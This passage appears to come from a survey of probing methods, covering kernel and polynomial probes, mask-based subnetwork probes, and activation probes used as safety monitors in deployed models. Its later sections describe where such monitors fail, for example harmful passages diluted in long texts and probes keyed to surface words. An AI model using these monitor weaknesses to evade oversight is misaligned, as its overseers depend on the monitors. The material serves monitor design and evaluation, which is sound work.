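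Kernel probes replace products of activations with a measure of similarity. The most common is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖²/2σ²), which is 1 when the representations h₁ and h₂ are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. A classifier that adds up weighted similarities to its training examples has one weight per example and can fit any labels to distinct representations. That is far too expressive for most probing, but a kernel can also be used for a more limited purpose.

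### Kernel versions of the syntax probe

Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe from 2019 predicts how many steps apart two words are in a dependency tree. Its prediction is the distance ‖Bh₁ − Bh₂‖. Researchers usually call the probe linear because B is a linear map, although the squared distance contains products of activations. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason to expect that BERT arranges syntax to suit this particular distance. They kept the matrix B and used a kernel κ to define other distances:

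distance² = κ(h₁, h₁) − 2κ(h₁, h₂) + κ(h₂, h₂)

If κ is (Bh₁)·(Bh₂), this is the original probe. Applying the RBF kernel to Bh₁ and Bh₂ gives

distance² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bh₁ − Bh₂‖²/2σ²)

B has the same number of weights in both cases. White and colleagues trained the probes on multilingual BERT in six languages, built a tree from each sentence's predicted distances, and counted the correct edges. The RBF kernel raised the share of correct edges from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. In Basque, Finnish, Korean and Turkish, the gain was 2.6 to 3.2 points. A polynomial kernel beat the original probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse in all six languages.

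The original probe can produce every tree that the RBF probe can. The RBF distance increases whenever ‖Bh₁ − Bh₂‖ does, so for any given B the two probes rank all pairs of words in the same order, and the tree-building algorithm uses only that order. The RBF probe's gain must therefore come from training, which found a better B. It does not follow, as White and colleagues concluded, that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly.

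White and colleagues describe a likely reason. The squared RBF distance can never exceed 2, while words in a tree may be ten steps apart, so training concentrates on words that are close together. This helps the probe find the tree's edges, but helps less with ordering longer distances, on which the RBF probe was the best of the four in only two languages. Some of the gain may also come from the regularisation that White and colleagues combined with the kernel.

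They suggest that the RBF kernel did well because it resembles BERT's attention. If every Bh has length 1, the kernel is proportional to exp((Bh₁)·(Bh₂)/σ²), which has the form of an attention weight before normalisation. But attention uses two matrices where the kernel uses one, and restricting the attentional probe of Pimentel and colleagues to one matrix made it about 5 bits worse. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and again found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one on BERT.

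### An argument from symmetry

White and colleagues chose their kernels because they were common in the literature on learning distances. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor instead try to derive the right family of probes from a principle.

Suppose two language models give every input the same output scores. Let h and h′ be their representations just before the last layer. Each output word has a vector of weights, and its score is the product of that vector with the representation. Assume that the representations and the weight vectors of each model span all d dimensions. One can then choose d words whose weight vectors are linearly independent and stack these vectors into square matrices, M for one model and M′ for the other. Because the scores are equal,

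M′h′ = Mh, so h′ = (M′)⁻¹Mh

The same invertible matrix, G = (M′)⁻¹M, turns h into h′ for every input. If the last layers also add constants to the scores, the representations may differ by a fixed shift too, which gives the affine map h′ = Gh + t. Requiring equal probabilities instead of equal scores leads to the same relation under slightly stronger assumptions.

Neither model's activations are more correct than the other's, so Lee and Kondor require a probe family to be stable under affine maps. If the family contains a probe for one model, it must also contain the probe that gives the same scores on the other. Otherwise a property could seem accessible in one model but not the other, even though the models differ only in their coordinates.

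They also require the family to be shallow, by which they mean a finite-dimensional linear space. Such a family consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. Their theorem states that the only families of continuous functions that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some degree, apart from the trivial family that contains only zero. Degree zero gives constants, degree one gives linear probes and degree two gives full quadratics.

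The proof starts with shifts, which are affine maps. If the family contains f(h), it also contains f(h + ε) and hence (f(h + ε) − f(h))/ε. This quotient approaches the derivative of f as ε goes to zero, so the family contains the derivatives of all its members. In a finite-dimensional space, a function and its successive derivatives cannot all be linearly independent, so every member must be a polynomial, an exponential, a sine, a cosine, or a combination of these through sums and products.

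Stretching the coordinates is also an affine map, so if the family contained eˣ, it would have to contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. These are linearly independent, so no finite list of functions could generate them all. The same reasoning rules out sines and cosines, leaving only polynomials. If the family contains one polynomial, it must also contain every other polynomial of the same or lower degree. For example, mixing coordinates turns x² into (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², and subtracting x² and y² leaves a multiple of xy. Taking derivatives gives the lower-degree polynomials.

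### Why sparse polynomials fail and low-rank ones pass

A full quadratic on 4,096 activations has too many coefficients for most datasets, so a researcher has to simplify it. One way is to allow only a few products of activations, but this fails the stability test. In the same example, a probe with the single term x² works in one model, but if x corresponds to the sum of two activations in the other model, the equivalent probe needs three terms.

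A rank-one product, which multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, keeps its form under an invertible linear map h′ = Gh. Substituting h = G⁻¹h′ turns u·h into ((G⁻¹)ᵀu)·h′, which is another weighted sum, and the same holds for the other factor. If the map also adds a shift, the probe's constants and linear part absorb the extra terms.

Lee and Kondor tested this on artificial data with 64 activations, using 20 random affine maps to change the coordinates. When they rewrote a fitted full quadratic for the new coordinates, its scores changed by about 10⁻¹¹ at most. A probe limited to 50 products had an R² of −18.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is as good as guessing the average. However, they kept the same 50 products and did not retrain the probe, so this result follows almost directly from the definition of the test.

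The theorem supports low-rank products only indirectly. It covers linear spaces, and rank-one products do not form one because the sum of two usually has rank two. They meet only the stability condition, which small MLPs also meet because ReLU(w·h + b) remains a ReLU of a weighted sum after any affine map. But sums of rank-one products are still at most quadratic, whereas sums of small MLPs can have any number of hidden units.

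This distinction is mathematically clear, but it is a poor guide to how much a probe can do by itself. By this definition, the full quadratic is shallow, even though it can fit arbitrary labels to more than eight million points (if they have no special alignment). The definition excludes the family of MLPs with two hidden units, each of which has only 8,197 weights.

The practical evidence for products is better. On the smallest Pythia model, Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates at random 20 times and retrained each kind of probe every time. Rank-one products had an average AUROC of 0.985 over five tasks, and linear probes 0.969. MLPs with a similar number of weights averaged 0.848, and their results varied widely with the choice of coordinates. An MLP can express the same functions in all these coordinate systems, so the variation must come from training, and better tuning might have reduced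 it.

Low-rank products can be hard to train too. Their loss is not convex, unlike that of the full quadratic. Lee and Kondor tried 30 to 50 random starting points for each probe and kept the best.

### Does a symmetry of the last layer apply to middle layers?

The thought experiment does not hold for middle layers, which most researchers probe, as Lee and Kondor did in their own experiments on language models. Two models with identical outputs can compute them differently. For example, one might compute xy in layer 10 and the other in layer 20. A linear probe at layer 15 would then find xy in the first model but not in the second. That is the correct result, because the models differ at that layer and no affine map connects their representations.

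A weaker argument is based on comparing a model with a recoded copy of itself. The layers of a transformer read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps, so one can change the stream's coordinates and adjust the maps to compensate. But the model also rescales the stream's vector before each layer reads it, in many models by dividing the vector by its length. Rotations preserve this length, but most other affine maps do not.

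More probe families pass the test if it requires stability under fewer symmetries. For example, w·h divided by the length of h is stable under rotation and comes from a finite-dimensional space, but it is not a polynomial. The rescaling also makes it closer than w·h to what the next layer receives.

The hidden units of a feed-forward layer have even fewer symmetries. Reordering or rescaling them doesn't change what the layer computes if the next weights compensate, but mixing two units generally does, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. A probe that uses a few products of individual units is stable under reordering and rescaling, so the sparse polynomials that fail at the last layer would pass here.

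Lee and Kondor concede that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could permit richer probe families. They still argue for a general rule because a family meant for every representation has to work at the last layer too. This is reasonable for someone who wants to use one family throughout a model, but it is not a reason to prefer polynomials at layer 15.

### Agreement between a subject and a verb

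Lee and Kondor's largest gain over linear probes on natural text came from a task that combines information from two words, predicting whether a subject and a verb agree in number. Using English text, they trained 30 linear probes on three Pythia models to detect grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, plural or in the past tense. They applied all 30 to both the subject and the verb, and a further probe had to predict agreement from the resulting 60 scores.

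In both classes, the subject and the verb came from different sentences, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising that two words belonged together. The training set had 4,000 pairs, half of which agreed. These are the AUROCs on new pairs:

| Parameters in the model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
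| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-one product beat the linear probe by 16.8, 19.0 and 20.0 points. It also beat the full quadratic, even though every rank-one product is itself a quadratic. The full quadratic overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training pairs. The rank-one product's AUROC was at most 0.029 lower on new pairs than on its training pairs. Restricting the form of the probe improved its predictions, as long as the form suited the task.

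Agreement is an exclusive-or by construction, so no linear probe could have detected it perfectly. If singular and plural words were equally common, a linear probe would have had an AUROC of about 0.5. The probe probably did better because singular words are more common. If both words were singular in 73% of the agreeing pairs, counting the singular words in each pair would give an AUROC of 0.73.

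The subject and the verb came from different sentences, so Pythia never processed them together and cannot have represented whether they agreed. It represented whether each word was singular or plural, and the probe computed the agreement. The experiment is therefore no evidence that Pythia stores anything in quadratic form.

With the network that multiplies two pictured digits, a rank-one product probe would succeed before the network has computed the product, as an MLP does, because the probe can multiply the digits itself. Restricting a probe's form only rules out computations that the form cannot express.

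The gains were much smaller for properties of single words, which the model might have combined itself. Lee and Kondor tested combinations of three features, such as whether a word is singular, a noun and a subject. Degree-two probes scored 0.2 to 2.0 AUROC points higher than linear ones, and degree three added at most 0.1 more.

They also tried to detect agreement from the largest model's raw activations, by multiplying each activation of the subject by the corresponding activation of the verb. This gave a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 86.3% for products of the scores from the three probes for grammatical number. But multiplying only corresponding activations ties the probe to one coordinate system, which they had argued against on theoretical grounds, so the result is weak evidence against products of weighted sums learned directly from the activations.

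Where a researcher wants to detect a combination, it does not matter that the probe does the combining. For example, a monitor might have to flag a chatbot that either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This is an exclusive-or of two things that linear probes can score, the risk of the request and the refusal in the response. A rank-one product of the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear combination. (Polynomial probes for safety monitoring in general use the same idea.)

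### Masks that select part of the model

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, restrict the probe in another way. Instead of putting a new network on top of the model, they switch off parts of the model until what remains performs the task. The probe computes

head(model(x; weights × masks))

where each mask is 0 or 1 and the head is a final classifier, which is linear for part-of-speech tagging. During training, each mask is a random number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent shifts its distribution, and a penalty on the expected share of nonzero masks favours smaller subnetworks.

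Cao and colleagues masked 72 blocks of weights in BERT, each a 768-by-768 matrix. Masking whole matrices takes 72 bits, masking neurons takes 55,296, and masking individual weights takes about 42 million. The masked model still combines information from the whole sentence, so this probe can read properties that a function of one word's final representation cannot.

They compared masks on neurons with an MLP probe on BERT's output, using the same kind of head for both. They also applied both probes to copies of BERT with random weights. The scores are accuracies for tagging, labelled attachment scores for parsing and F1 for named entities, all in per cent:

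| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Masks | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Masks | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Masks | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that masks are better at finding what a model has learned and worse at learning the task themselves. Their results clearly support the second claim only for named entity recognition, with slight support from parsing when the embeddings are also random. On part-of-speech tagging, masks scored higher than the MLP even on the random models. But the gap between trained and random BERT was larger with masks in every comparison, so masks are better at telling the two apart.

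The masks also indicate which layers a task depends on. In trained BERT, the subnetworks for part-of-speech tagging were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for dependencies in higher layers, and those for named entities higher still. In the model with random layers, the subnetworks were spread evenly across the layers.

However, choosing masks is itself a way of training a network. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted an image classifier to new tasks using masks alone. A subnetwork may therefore perform a computation that the intact model never carries out, so its success is weaker evidence about the intact model than the small number of bits suggests.

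The comparison of complexity also favours masks. Cao and colleagues report that masks kept high accuracy on tagging and parsing with only 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. They simplified the MLP by lowering the rank of its hidden layer:

ReLU(LayerNorm(UVᵀh))

With a rank of 1, Vᵀh is a single number, and after normalisation the head receives little more than its sign. The simplest masks, by contrast, can leave BERT intact and pass all 768 activations to the head, whose weights do not count towards the 72 bits. On this scale, an ordinary linear probe on BERT's output would have a complexity of zero. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

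Belinkov describes methods that train no parameters. They score pairs of words using a model's attention weights or the distances between its representations, then pass the scores to a standard parsing algorithm. Belinkov suggests placing these methods at the low end of the complexity scale, but adds that one could also count the parsing algorithm's complexity.

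## The case for judging probes as classifiers, by performance alone

A company that uses a probe to flag dangerous requests needs to know how many of them the probe catches, how often it flags harmless ones, and what it costs to run. It doesn't need to know whether the model had already identified a request as dangerous or the probe did so from simpler features. An expressive probe that computes the property itself is an advantage if it does so reliably on new conversations. Control tasks and untrained networks help researchers separate the model's work from the probe's, so the company doesn't need them.

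Google has deployed probes in its language model Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind them. The main alternative is to have a second language model check every request, which can double the compute required if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe needs far less compute because it reuses activations that the first model computes anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their main probe takes about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a monitor with 8 billion parameters.

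How a probe reaches its answers still matters indirectly. The same probe flagged a harmless message about using the "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A probe that relies on such words can do well on held-out examples from the same source as its training data but fail on conversations from other sources. Judging probes by performance therefore requires test data that differ from the training data in the ways that real conversations will.

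### Accuracy at a working threshold

AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, but a monitor uses only one. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which the model's answers could have serious consequences. Their best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets unlike the training data. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

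Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes. In a million conversations, the probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and flag 9,990 others, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. This would be unacceptable if every flag blocked a user, but it may be fine if flags only send conversations to a more expensive monitor, which would then check about 1% of the traffic.

Such an arrangement is called a cascade. Usually the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. In one test by McKenzie and colleagues, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor handled only the 40% of cases nearest the probe's median score, and the two together did as well as the monitor did alone on every case. The Gemini researchers sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured a lower error than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the error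 bars were wide. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which a cascade kept most of a language model's accuracy and used little more compute than the probe alone.

A weak probe can therefore be useful if it makes different mistakes from the monitor that follows it. The best probe for a cascade is the one that makes the whole system most accurate for a given amount of compute, even if another probe is more accurate on its own.

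### Combining the tokens

A monitor has to give one answer for a text that may have thousands of tokens, each with its own representation. The simplest solution is to average the representations and apply a linear probe to the result. This is the same as scoring each token with the same probe and averaging the scores. A probe can also use only the last token, or take the highest score of any token.

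An attention probe uses one vector, q, to weight the tokens and another, v, to score them. It computes

a₁ = exp(q·h₁) / (exp(q·h₁) + exp(q·h₂) + …)

score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + …

where h₁ is the first token's representation and a₁ is its weight. If q is zero, all tokens have equal weight and the probe simply averages. Some versions have several heads, each with its own q and v, and add up their scores.

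For a text with one token, this is a linear probe. For longer texts it isn't, because the weights also depend on the activations. But each token's score is still linear, so the probe cannot detect an exclusive-or of two features within a token, whereas an MLP can. Papers often report gains from better pooling together with gains from nonlinear scoring of tokens. Separating them is useful because a researcher can improve the pooling without making the scoring more expressive, and vice versa.

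McKenzie and colleagues compared six probes that differ only in how they pool linear token scores. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on other data, including medical records and conversations with chatbots. The attention probe, the plain average and an average weighted toward higher-scoring tokens did best, and performed about equally well. The probe that used only the last token was consistently poor, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

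The research group EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models in 2025 and found that the best pooling method depends on the dataset. On one collection of datasets, averaging over tokens mostly beat using only the last token. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging on these datasets, while those with one head had mixed results. On another collection, using the last token mostly beat averaging, and attention probes had no clear advantage over using the last token. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes mostly perform about as well as the better of the two simpler methods for a given dataset.

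Part of the apparent gain from attention depended on how EleutherAI trained the simpler averaging probes. When it trained both with AdamW, an optimiser designed for neural networks, attention probes with eight heads beat averaging probes on every dataset in the first collection. When it trained the averaging probes with L-BFGS, which is well suited to logistic regression, they improved and beat the attention probes on a few datasets.

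### Very long texts

Averaging a linear probe's scores over all tokens works badly when a short harmful passage sits within a long harmless text. If the probe gives each of ten consecutive harmful tokens a score of 5 and each of 990 harmless ones a score of −1, the average is −0.94, close to the −1 that an entirely harmless text would get. But the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5 with the passage and −1 without it.

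However, taking a maximum gives a long text more chances of a false alarm. If one stretch of harmless text in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by accident, and these accidents are independent, a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a text of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to cause one. The long harmless prompts in the Gemini tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that took the highest-scoring token for each of its 20 heads flagged 82% of these prompts.

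These are some of the Gemini results, in per cent. Except where noted, the researchers trained the probes without long texts. The weighted error combines nine error rates, including the four shown here, and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic much more heavily than missed attacks.

| Monitor | Missed attacks, long texts | False alarms, long texts | Missed attacks, several turns | False alarms, several turns | Weighted error |
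|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 | 8.6 |
| MLP and attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| MLP and attention in windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| MLP and attention, trained on long texts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 2.0 |

The moving average comes from Anthropic's 2025 study. Both linear probes in the table are trained the same way, as an ordinary averaging probe, and differ only in how they pool the scores after training. At each token, the moving average is half the token's score plus half the previous moving average, and the text's score is the highest value the average reaches. The moving average cut the share of attacks missed in long texts from 99.1% to 1.7%, but sharply increased false alarms.

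Which linear probe is better depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Averaging has the lower weighted error, at 6.2% against 8.6% for the moving average. If all nine error rates counted equally, the moving average would have the lower error, at 15.8% against 35.0%. Performance alone therefore doesn't settle the choice of probe until someone has decided how many false alarms to accept in order to catch another attack.

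The attention probes in the table pass every token through a small MLP before pooling, so their advantage over the linear probes combines the gains from the MLP and from the pooling. Even with the MLP, the probes with ordinary attention missed 87.9% of attacks in long texts. The windowed version changes only the pooling, by computing a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and taking the highest, and it missed 3.0%.

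Training the ordinary attention probe on long texts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to test about 2,500 probe designs. It found designs that take a maximum over tokens, and the best had a weighted error of 2.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the windowed probe's.

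The cyberattack results may understate how well a linear probe can do, because the linear probes may have been trained with unsuitable settings. In a separate test on public datasets, the same training set-up gave linear probes a median AUROC of only 0.81, which the Gemini researchers attribute to settings chosen for much larger probes. Kantamneni and colleagues, who introduced attention probes in 2025, reached 0.95 on the same datasets with logistic regression, which is also a linear probe. The Gemini researchers' attention probe reached 0.98. Better training therefore improved the linear probe by 0.14, more than four times the remaining gap of 0.03.

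### Nonlinearity with the same pooling

All the probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* take a prompt's average representation z as their input, so differences between them don't come from pooling. The paper introduces truncated polynomial classifiers, which compute

score = b + w·z + λ₁(u₁·z)² + λ₂(u₂·z)² + … + μ₁(v₁·z)³ + …

and continue in the same way up to the fifth degree. After the linear part, b + w·z, each degree adds 64 weighted sums of the activations, raised to that power and multiplied by a learned coefficient. Two squares are enough to solve exclusive-or, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

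The researchers trained the probe one degree at a time. They first trained the linear probe, then froze its weights and trained the squares to improve its predictions, then froze those and trained the cubes. The probe therefore gives usable predictions after any degree. When they trained all the degrees together for the final prediction only, the predictions from lower degrees were unreliable.

The monitor can therefore spend more computation on hard cases. It computes the linear part first and stops if the estimated probability of harm is close enough to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds the squares and checks again, and so on. With well-chosen stopping thresholds, this was often about as accurate as computing the whole polynomial for every prompt.

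Stopping early saves a large share of the probe's computation but little computation overall. For Gemma-3-27B, the linear part has 5,377 weights and each further degree adds 344,128, for a total of about 1.38 million. If 95% of prompts stopped after the linear part and the rest needed all five degrees, the average would be about 74,000 weights per prompt. But the full polynomial takes only about 1.4 million multiplications for a whole prompt, while the language model takes roughly 27 billion for every token. Stopping early matters much more when the next stage is another language model.

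The researchers trained the probes on WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, and tested them on another 1,700. This table gives the probes' F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe detects with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
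| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by less than 1.5 points on every model and by almost nothing on Qwen3-30B, even though it had more than 200 times as many weights. With 1,700 test prompts, the smaller differences could easily be chance. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma-3-27B, accuracy rose by almost ten points for prompts about private information and prompts about social stereotypes. A company that cares about those categories might well choose the polynomial, since even 1.4 million weights take very little compute to run.

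These gains from nonlinearity are small compared with the effect of pooling on long texts. But the experiments measured different tasks, and averaging before applying a polynomial may limit the gains. Two features that never occur in the same token can both contribute to the average, so the polynomial can detect that a prompt contains both, but not whether they occurred together. The Gemini probes avoid this problem by applying their MLP to each token before pooling. On one public dataset about everyday morality, the Gemini researchers' attention probe had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.86 in Kantamneni and colleagues' earlier tests. The Gemini researchers suggest that the MLP may explain the gap, although their probe also had more heads.

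### Few labels

Developers may have very few examples of the behaviour they most want to detect, such as a model deceiving its users, and thousands of examples of ordinary behaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes in this situation by training them to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Each training set contained between one and ten spam emails, and either the same number of ordinary emails or 1,750.

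Using all 1,750 negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 9.3 percentage points. For detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 honest answers as negative examples, the gains were 0.055 and 3.4 points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negative examples hardly changed the AUROC. Adding spam that a language model wrote in the style of the real examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many generated examples reduced accuracy, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style.

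Attention probes had a lower AUROC in the tests with many more ordinary emails than spam, but often caught a high share of spam when the numbers were equal. The training may explain this. The researchers gave the rare class more weight when training linear probes but describe no such correction for attention probes. They also used fixed training settings, since setting aside some of a handful of examples for tuning would leave even fewer for training.

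McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that averaging did best with small training sets and that attention probes needed more data to overtake it. Wu and Wei's learning curves showed a similar reversal. A developer with few labels therefore has good reason to start with a linear probe and simple pooling, whatever the model's representations are like.

### Do simpler probes generalise better?

Simple probes are less prone to overfitting, so one might expect them to do better on new kinds of data. The clearest evidence for this comes from *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used probes to grade student essays written for eight prompts. The researchers tested probes on each prompt's essays after training them on essays for the other seven. They measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and larger disagreements lower the score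 more.

| Model | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.654 | 0.554 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.631 | 0.500 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.652 | 0.587 |

The linear probe outperformed the MLP by a wide margin on all three models, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Chi and colleagues trained a probe on every attention head and reported the head that did best on the test essays, which inflates both scores. They report only one MLP design, with 256 hidden units, and no results for new essays on familiar prompts, so the MLP may have done poorly on those too.

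The results for individual aspects of the essays suggest the same explanation. The MLP trailed the linear probe by at most 0.025 on overall quality, which graders scored for all eight prompts, but by 0.08 to 0.29 on organisation, which they scored for only four. With one prompt held out, the MLP could learn about organisation from only three, so too little data or too little training could explain its failure. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models encode these aspects linearly. The linear probe's success supports this, but the MLP's failure doesn't, because an MLP of that size can closely imitate a linear probe.

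*Beyond Linear Probes* reports the opposite result. The researchers trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on three other datasets without further training. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the linear probe had an F1 of 46%, an MLP 53% and the polynomial probe 58%. The polynomial probe caught more of the toxic prompts than the linear probe and flagged fewer harmless ones, 8.0% compared with 12.5%. On a dataset of text for content moderation, the F1 scores were 66%, 67% and 69%, respectively. On the third dataset, which contains only harmful prompts, the linear probe missed two of 200 and the polynomial probe missed none.

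These tests used one layer of one model. In the same paper's main results, the polynomial probe's lead over the linear probe sometimes shrank on prompts less like the training data. On Qwen3-30B, the lead fell from 1.9 points on held-out prompts from the training set to less than 0.1 on the separate test set, but on gpt-oss-20b it grew from 0.8 points to 1.4.

The general claim that simpler probes generalise better is therefore not well supported. They often do better when labels are scarce, as in the tests of social-bias probes, but that is because more expressive probes overfit, which also hurts them on new examples of a familiar kind. With tens of thousands of labels, the more expressive probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* transferred at least as well as simpler ones. For long texts, the choice of pooling mattered more than expressiveness or the number of labels. The simplest probe in the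 Gemini tests missed 99% of attacks in long texts because it averaged over all tokens, and an average over a million tokens is very different from an average over a short prompt.

Some errors on new data come from a change in what counts as harmful. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but both the polynomial and the MLP flagged it after training on WildGuardMix. No probe family can correct for a standard that its training labels don't reflect, but a few labels from the new setting can help. McKenzie and colleagues found that fine-tuning their probes on 32 conversations from the target datasets improved them, and that with more examples the probes outperformed the best language model they had prompted to do the same task.

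## How much more nonlinear probes recover on language tasks, and why

For most properties of single words, MLP probes beat linear ones by less than three percentage points. The gap is often larger when the answer depends on sentence structure, and it reached 18 points for detecting grammatical errors. Some of these gaps come from the probes or their training rather than from how the network stores the property.

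### The measured gaps

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes for 17 tasks on ELMo, BERT and similar models. For four difficult tasks, they also trained MLPs with 1,024 hidden units on ELMo. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compared probes for morphological properties such as case, number and tense. It tested mT5, which reads pieces of words, and ByT5, which reads single bytes. The table also includes results from Hewitt and Liang and from *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which tested 25 models.

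| Task | Model | Linear | MLP | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | ELMo | 97.2 | 97.3 | 0.1 | Hewitt and Liang |
| Inflection, such as plural or past tense | Llama-3-8B | 97.4 | 97.7 | 0.3 | *Model Internal Sleuthing* |
| Morphology | mT5 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 2.2 | *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* |
| Morphology | ByT5 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 2.3 | *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* |
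| Dependency edges | ELMo | 89.0 | 92.3 | 3.3 | Hewitt and Liang |
| Named entities | ELMo | 82.9 | 87.2 | 4.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Lexeme | Llama-3-8B | 79.6 | 85.7 | 6.1 | *Model Internal Sleuthing* |
| Phrase three levels above a word | ELMo | 67.5 | 78.8 | 11.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Grammatical errors | ELMo | 29.4 | 47.5 | 18.1 | Liu and colleagues |

The scores for named entities and grammatical errors are F-scores, and the others are percentage accuracies. A lexeme is a word regardless of its inflection, so "walk" and "walked" are the same lexeme. For dependency edges, the simpler probe is bilinear, because a linear probe cannot relate two words.

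Other comparisons also show small gaps on word properties. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) averaged results over 247 tasks, using an MLP with 50 hidden units as its standard probe. Removing the ReLU, removing the whole hidden layer, doubling its size or adding a second one hardly changed the average. Of these tests, removing the ReLU best isolates the effect of nonlinearity, because the number of weights stays the same. An average over so many tasks could still hide a few large gaps.

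For representations of whole sentences, *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) found that logistic regression came close to an MLP on most properties. With one of the better encoders, the MLP beat logistic regression by more than 3% on three tasks: predicting the depth of the sentence's syntax tree, detecting whether a word had been replaced with an unsuitable one, and detecting whether two clauses had been swapped.

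### Control tasks on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang used news text with 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, keeping every tag about as common as in the real data. They built a second control task for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

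Each cell of this table shows accuracy on the real task, then selectivity, both in percentage points. The default MLPs have 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Default | With dropout | Chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | Linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
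| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

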